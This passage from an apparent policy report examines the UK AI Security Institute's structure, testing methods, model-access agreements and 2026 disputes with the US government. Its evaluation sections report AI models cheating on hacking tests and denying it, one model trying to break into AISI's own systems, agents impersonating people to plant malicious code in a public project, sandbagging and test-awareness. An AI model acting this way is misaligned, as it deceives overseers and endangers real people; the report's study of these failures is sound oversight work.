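The committee's task is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and the new structure combines the same aims. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, now leads on getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce, separate from the one Hogarth chaired in 2023, runs overall strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and its aims include growth and better public services. Keeping these functions close together means that AISI can warn the people buying and promoting AI before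 they commit themselves, but it also gives those who oversee AISI more reasons to dislike a warning.

### Expertise outside the Institute

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has specialists and intelligence that AISI lacks. The Budget gave it a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The NCSC will also have a training centre in Manchester for government cyber and AI experts. In November 2024, ministers launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with about £8 million. The laboratory is a partnership of government agencies, universities and companies that studies how AI affects national security.

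The sector regulators, on whom official policy depends, have much less expertise. In April 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Kirkhope told the Lords that the government had admitted the regulators' capabilities "needed much enhancement". Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied by pointing to the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that helps regulators deal with new technologies (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). In January 2026 a minister cited the same office and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four large regulators coordinate their work (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Neither body can test a frontier model. In February 2024 ministers set aside £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, less than a sixth of AISI's current annual funding.

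The officials who best understand frontier models work at AISI, which has no power over the companies that make them. Many of the regulators that do have legal powers would struggle to examine a model at all. AISI can advise them, but its hundred technical staff can't do that for every sector and also keep up with the models.

Even central departments have trouble finding skilled people. In March 2026, DSIT listed a failure to build enough digital skills among its ten main risks. By then it had set up a team to bring leading AI specialists into government and was using an exchange programme to borrow outside experts.

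### Other countries

Britain spends far more on AISI than the United States spends on its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article compares this with £360 million for AISI, but that figure seems to cover several years. AISI's annual budget is £66 million (about $88 million), nearly nine times the American figure.

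A bigger budget does not guarantee better access to models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and AISI published findings six days after the company announced it. Later that year the US government showed that it could cut off foreign testers, however well funded. The American centre is small, but its government has legal authority over most of the leading developers.

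Japan set up its institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute has concentrated on guidance about how to evaluate AI and, like AISI, is not a regulator. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. A company breaks no law by refusing to work with AISI, but it risks a penalty if it refuses a lawful request from the AI Office.

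Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore have also formed similar institutes. AISI will exchange staff with Australia's new institute, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments. This gives Britain influence abroad but draws on the same limited group of specialists.

### How far the 2025 renaming narrowed the remit

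Critics saw the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name as a retreat. The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The group saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security. A few months later AISI appointed Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, as interim director. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer thought the appointment was likely to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies.

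Hogarth answered the charge on the day of the renaming by saying the focus had been on security from the start (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology). This is only partly right, since harm to society was one of the four priorities for testing in 2023. Work on AI's influence over people and on society's resilience has continued, but ministers ruled out bias as a focus. Complaints about bias are now left to equality and data protection regulators, which have much less technical support.

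AISI continued to research loss of control after its renaming. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the Institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". AISI still lists research on whether models behave as intended, how people can oversee models that do not, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. The renaming did little harm to this work, though closer links with the security services may mean that the public sees less of it.

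### Turnover and independence

AISI's leadership has been unstable. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as director in autumn 2025, and de Zoete took over less than a year later. Leung gave up both her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In two months, AISI changed its director, parent department and chief technology officer, and lost the adviser who linked it to Downing Street.

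Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Hogarth had warned in July that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. DSIT had itself been unstable. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale and "perpetual restructuring" among its failings. But AISI moved as a unit, and Burnikell and Hogarth have been there since the Taskforce, so it probably kept more of its knowledge than its leadership changes suggest. Departures among the technical staff would be a better measure, but official reports give only the total.

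Movement between government and the AI companies is a more awkward problem. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, which funds AI research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford did not work for AISI, but many of its staff came from AI developers and could expect to earn far more by going back. Barring them from doing so for a year or two would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also put off some of the people AISI most needs.

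Money from the companies creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new government AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is twice the public money going into it. The lab is separate from AISI, but the offer would give ministers one more reason to stay on good terms with companies they may later have to regulate.

There is little sign that any of this has made AISI timid. AISI bluntly told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques are weak. The letter also raised concerns about AI that improves AI, as Anthropic did that week. But people who learned the field in the same few laboratories may share the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

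AISI's specialists can also make the mistakes they look for in others. During tests in July 2026, the Institute gave models unrestricted internet access without supervising them closely enough, and 10 of the 122 systems under test targeted real websites, according to Eastern Eye. None of the attempts caused harm outside the test. AISI stopped some of its testing, tightened its controls and reported the incident to the NCSC and the Information Commissioner.

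## How the Institute tests a model, and what a test can show

The July 2026 test in which AI agents targeted real websites began as a routine hacking exercise. AISI gave it to several models to see how far each would get, and has run such exercises in various forms since 2023. Ministers now rely on such results. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Andy Burnham drew on AISI's estimates of how fast models are getting better at hacking when he warned MPs of a tipping point on 30 November.

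### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports its tests of the Anthropic model. The work followed the Institute's usual sequence.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally tests a model through a connection provided by the developer, who keeps the model itself. AISI sends instructions and receives answers. The version it tests is a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model that may still change. AISI sometimes gets this version before the public does, or with different safeguards. In its first year, it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks, because it could learn most from them about where the field was going.

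Next, AISI chooses which risk to test for. It has separate tests for hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work unaided, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The published tests of Mythos Preview covered hacking.

AISI tests a model's hacking ability with two sorts of task. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to break into a target system to retrieve a flag, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI's suite had 95 such tasks, at four levels of difficulty, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The hardest would challenge someone with ten years' experience. The second sort of task uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would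 need 20 hours to finish it.

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester set it up badly. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. They improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in stages, and they let the model use more tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold. The model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best scaffold, it reached a 25 per cent success rate using about 13 per cent of the tokens it needed with an unimproved one.

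The token budget can affect a model's results even more. When Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, raised one OpenAI model's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

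Scoring a hacking task is fairly easy, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. There is no single right plan for a biology experiment, so AISI has other AI models mark each plan out of ten against a list of requirements. A score below five means the plan lacks something essential. AISI had some of the plans tried in a laboratory to check that the marks were meaningful. It also repeats tasks, usually ten times for each model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

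Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert-level flag tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, a standard calculation puts the true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but the difference could be due to chance.

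AISI compares such scores with human performance to give them a meaning outside the test. It timed experts as they attempted more than a third of its narrow hacking tasks, and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. For biology and chemistry, people with doctorates or equivalent experience answered the same questions as the models.

AISI then passes its findings to the developer, which can strengthen the model's safeguards before a wider release but does not have to. AISI also briefs ministers and, The Star reported, works with the national security agencies to prepare for new threats.

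The public sees only part of the work. NIST (2024), the American standards agency, published a detailed report on a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model, covering agent design, task costs and uncertainty in the results. AISI's own summaries are often shorter, and it withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions.

### Abilities, safeguards and behaviour

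The Mythos Preview exercise was a capability test, which measured what the model could do when AISI told it to attack and gave it the means. The test helps show how much harm a determined person could do with the model, but it shows little about whether the company's protections would stop that person, or what the model would do without being told to attack.

AISI tests a model's protections by having staff pose as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's protections took more than seven hours and required a new method.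 AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The need for seven hours of a specialist's time would deter a casual user, but probably not a hostile state. The improvement was also uneven. The same model could be much easier to break on other subjects, and some recent models could be broken with basic methods that anyone could look up. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it, which is encouraging for legislators because a law can require developers to do that work.

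Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which an agent could tamper with software that other people depend on, although its task did not authorise this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with the software more often than the company's earlier models did. Simulations let AISI observe this behaviour without endangering anyone, but the results are less reliable if the simulation is unconvincing.

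### Two years of results

The Trends Report's main measurements show large gains from low starting points.

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | About 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself elsewhere | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models, summer 2025 |
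| Open-ended biology questions | Below human experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score, 2025 |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | First model to beat experts, mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score, 2025 |

The last two rows can mislead, because models that scored well above the human experts still got many answers wrong. The experts scored only 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a model 60 per cent better scored about 61 per cent. On laboratory advice the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models about 83 per cent.

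The figures on self-copying come from 11 tasks, including passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. The best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, but badly at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. To copy itself in the real world, a model would have to manage all the stages in order without anyone noticing, so an average across separate tasks is weak evidence of whether it could.

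AISI came closer to measuring real harm in a study that asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for a difficult virology task. The odds of producing a workable procedure were 4.7 times as high for those using a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Someone who can write a workable procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

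The report does not name the models or companies behind its results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) described the report's purpose as cutting through hype and misinformation. Anonymous trends are adequate for that, but they would not help a minister decide what to do about a particular company.

### How fast task lengths are growing

AISI's most quoted measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length means the time a human expert would need, and the model may take more or less. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

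If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the following formula gives its length after t months:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

Here T0 is the starting length and d is the doubling time in months. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every eight months, it doubles three times in two years and reaches 8 hours, about a working day. If it doubles every five months, it doubles 4.8 times in the same period and reaches about 28 hours, most of a working week.

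In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then added Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

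Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software work since late 2024. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's test suite, though all three groups use much the same method, so their results could share its faults.

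Anyone who extends the line into the future assumes that whatever produced past gains, such as more computing power and better training, will keep producing them at the same pace. AISI calls its curve neither a prediction nor a law. Small changes in the doubling time also have large effects later. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours at the faster rate and 28 at the slower.

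The test is also running out of tasks that are hard for the newest models. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with older models' results. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate a horizon for the newest models because they hardly ever failed. The 28-hour figure therefore refers to tasks longer than any in the suite.

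A long time horizon also does not mean that a model can do any job of that length, because AISI's tasks are self-contained and have a definite answer. Much of the work that would matter for recursive self-improvement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, has neither feature.

### Models that cheat

A high score is evidence of ability only if the model got it without cheating. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

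AISI used another AI model to read the record of each attempt and flag suspicious actions. It checked this monitor against cases people had found by hand. Every model AISI studied tried to cheat in some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave the rates: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, since the monitor could miss cases.

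More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that the details of a developer's training matter a good deal, so developers may be able to reduce the problem. But companies have known about this behaviour for more than a year and have not got rid of it.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the forbidden action. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

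AISI has people read the records behind its published results to check that cheating has not inflated a score, and it knows of no case they missed. This takes time, and there is little of it when a release is days away. Checking also does not always make a result reliable. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one notable case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and the model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published this account on 21 July 2026, and four days later another of its tests began to go wrong in much the same way.

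### The Mythos 5 test

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Eastern Eye mistakenly reported 122 as the number of AI systems in the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both were common practice among testers.

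Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to try to persuade the person in charge, who refused.

No one had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete the exercise, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the limits of the exercise. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

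It is hard to infer how the model would behave in ordinary use, because AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in an exercise. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its own incidents, in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that believes everything around it is fictional may act differently when it knows the consequences are real. But a customer's agent could also mistake a real system for a practice one, and the damage would not depend on what the agent believed.

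The activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. That delay is awkward for a government assessing AISI's competence. Staff stopped everything within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI has since said that it will give a test internet access only where there is a specific reason, watch tests in real time and check that tasks can be solved as intended. It also asked METR to review what happened.

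### What a clean result leaves open

The five other models in that exercise did nothing unauthorised, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each, which is too few to prove much.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is rough for nine runs, where the exact bound is about 28 per cent. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so a company that used the model for a million tasks a day might see 3,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, AISI would need three million clean runs.

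Even this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of use. In July they were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. A thousand runs that can influence one another may provide much less information than a thousand independent ones.

The formula also works only if the tester would notice a failure. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. It found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. Taken at face value, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.11 per cent. But the search relied on an automated monitor reading what models wrote, so it would have missed a model that held back without writing about it. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to. It has also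 tried to detect this from a model's internal activity, which worked well on small models but less well when a larger model did a more complicated task.

Some models can tell that they are being tested. In a few of the 2,700 records, a model noticed this and acted differently. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed test environment and letting it explore. Despite precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

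Tests are also limited by time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examined a 24-hour review that Anthropic had introduced before deploying its agents more widely inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and that a short review could not easily reproduce long tasks on a network. The think tank concluded that pre-release tests are necessary but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

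A model can also change after the test but keep the same name. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI had reported on could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second cyber range, but a checkpoint from weeks later completed it in three of ten attempts.

Tests differ from real use in ways that can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-guarded company network. AISI is building harder ones. But it often cannot retrain a model for a task, as an attacker with an open-weight model could, and it doesn't always build the best scaffold. AISI believes that on balance it may be underestimating what models can do.

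### What a law could do with a test result

A model's success in a test shows more than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task proves the model has the ability, and so sets a lower bound on what it can do. Success is weaker evidence if the model cheated, but people can check for cheating by reading the record of the test. A model may fail only because the tester did not try hard enough to draw out the ability, and reading the record cannot settle whether that happened.

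It would therefore be much safer for a law to use a test result to trigger further requirements than to certify that a model is safe. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, which is good evidence that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once inside. That could justify requiring a developer to show stronger safeguards, accept closer inspection or release the model in stages. If the trigger is too sensitive, the result is some unnecessary scrutiny. But a certificate based on the absence of bad results could lead buyers, insurers and ministers to relax when nobody knows whether the model is safe.

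There is a case for giving certificates to weak models. If a model fails even beginners' hacking tasks by a wide margin, after a serious effort to help it succeed, a tester can reasonably conclude that it could not carry out an expert attack. AISI published a template for this "inability" argument in 2024. But the argument works only for weak models. The models that most worry ministers now pass AISI's hardest tasks, so their developers would have to rely on evidence about safeguards and behaviour, where a clean record is least informative.

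If a test result is the trigger, a developer that runs the test itself could stay below the threshold by using a poor scaffold or a small token budget, without lying. The rules would have to specify the token budget, the number of attempts and who does the testing, and require a new test when the developer changes the model. A fixed test also becomes outdated quickly. The Last Ones was unsolved until models from two companies solved it within weeks, and open-weight models were only months behind. Parliament would do better to put the principle in an Act and let an expert body update the tests.

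A company facing legal consequences would want to see how AISI reached its result and would have grounds to challenge a finding based on ten attempts. AISI has so far been able to keep its most sensitive methods secret and leave models unnamed because its findings are not legally binding. If they were, a court or tribunal would need a way to examine those methods without publishing them.

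## Access to models by agreement

No law requires a developer to let AISI test a model before release. AISI can pay to use a model on general sale, and it can download an open-weight one. It needs the developer's consent to test a model that is unreleased or available only to chosen customers. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model for chosen customers that AISI had not tested. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House wanted British testers to wait until the US government had finished its own checks.

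### The Bletchley pledges

The ten companies that met ministers at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed government testing of new models before and after release. They did not specify which models, how early, or how much testers would see. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to let the AI Security Institute test a model before release. A month later the Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published results, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy, and all came from models that the public could already use.

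This did not prove that any company had broken a promise. AISI may have tested unreleased models without publishing the results, and a company that had promised only to cooperate could say it was still working out how to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published the same month, argued that AISI's approach did not provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary access.

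Access then improved through agreement. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and they later tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. At that stage the US government was helping Britain get access to American models. Labour ministers later planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The plan would not necessarily have given AISI any right of access.

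### What the agreements provide

By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that developers including Google DeepMind were giving AISI recent "core" frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

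Public statements about these arrangements give few details. In February 2025, for example, DSIT (2025) published a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "continue to work closely" with AISI on researching and evaluating AI, but he did not commit Anthropic to handing over any particular model by a set date. Outsiders therefore have to infer most of the terms from what AISI has been able to do.

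AISI can get more access to models than customers have. It ran its July 2026 hacking tests with some safety filters disabled. Developers also share some internal information, such as the figures on automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied for the November letter to Andy Burnham. But the companies chose which figures to supply, and no published arrangement lets AISI search their records for others.

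Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Every outside tester with a powerful, unprotected model is another target for thieves and hostile states. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix that matches types of access to their risks.

There is no public minimum period for AISI's tests. In June 2026, KEYT reported that a US executive order issued that month asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release, but that officials had not yet set up the process. Even 30 days may be too short to investigate behaviour that appears only during prolonged use.

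It is also unclear who makes the final decision on what is published. AISI named Mythos Preview when it published its results in April 2026, but did not name the models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer that disliked a published result could delay sharing its next model, so AISI has a reason to be tactful even if no company can formally veto publication.

If AISI objects to a release, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it can't stop the release or require a change. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, gives this weakness as a reason why AISI is no substitute for regulation. Developers told MPs in the autumn that they would not release unsafe models, but they still decide for themselves whether a model is safe, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

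### April to July 2026

The arrangement worked well in April. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations, mostly American, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. AISI also received it, and the tests it published led to quick action. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk of cyber-attack two days after AISI published, but that Britain had no power to enforce anything based on AISI's findings.

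Anthropic also gave AISI access to the next two models in the series, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch in June. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with this access, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model. A peer said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

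The order applied to foreigners wherever they were. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The government cited national security and a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, and by the end of that month AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests.

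The White House had meanwhile begun to make requests as well as issue orders. In late June, two of its offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the lists of organisations allowed early access to such models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary.

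### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved Glasswing partners. About a week later the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had not given it to AISI beforehand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT said this was the first time AISI had not had access to a major model before launch, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. A Cabinet Office spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, Burnham's reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, addressed the risks and benefits of AI but did not mention access.

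Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported. If so, Anthropic had not singled Britain out. De Zoete added that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, though that range might not include the most important model.

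On 24 September, two days after Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Politico relied on two unnamed people, one a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither company commented, and the White House did not reply to reporters. The British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold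 models from UK agency*.

Somebody in the White House therefore probably made the request, but its date, wording and force are unknown. The link to Mythos 5.1 is also an inference. Anthropic has said that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners, which is consistent with the link but doesn't prove it. The senior official told Politico that a US review came first for "every new frontier model". AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so either the US had finished reviewing Astra by then or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

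On 12 October Narayan said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitatble', minister warns* said this reversed a White House ban after Narayan had lobbied against it, and ITPro wrote that AISI again had access to major American models before release. Both accounts claim more than Narayan said. He spoke of working to "retain" access rather than regain it, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed losing access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. The testing of Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that the White House had relented, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

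On how long the arrangement might last, he told reporters that countries that rely on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What AISI could do without the model

In those six weeks, AISI could still study Mythos 5, which it had run in July, and compare it with GPT-6 Astra and open-weight models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 on the same day as Mythos 5.1, and AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 as a customer, with the safeguards in place, to get a rough idea of what the new generation could do.

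ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described Mythos 5.1 as having relaxed safeguards, so a refusal by Fable 5.1 would have shown little about how Mythos 5.1 would respond. Without access to the restricted model, AISI could not find weaknesses for Anthropic to fix before launch, tell British hospitals or banks what attacks to expect from a model of this strength, or check Anthropic's own safety findings. It also had no way to demand those findings or an explanation.

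The immediate danger to Britain was probably small because few organisations had the model, but the precedent is more serious. An adviser that has access to most models can still miss the most capable one, and ministers may not find out until after launch. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, they may never find out.

### The bargain behind voluntary access

Access by agreement has advantages. AISI could test Mythos Preview and publish within days because no lawyer had to decide whether the model met a statutory definition or what a formal notice covered. Developers also have more reason to show weaknesses to a body that can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. This is a good argument against giving AISI the power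 to impose fines, but a weaker one against a legal duty that another body enforces.

AISI can also offer companies free testing in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so a company that denies it access loses some of the best free testing available. He called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects this advantage to matter less as Washington comes to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it gave up its approach to regulating online speech. He was not speaking for the US government, but his remark shows how easily access could be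 tied to an unrelated dispute.

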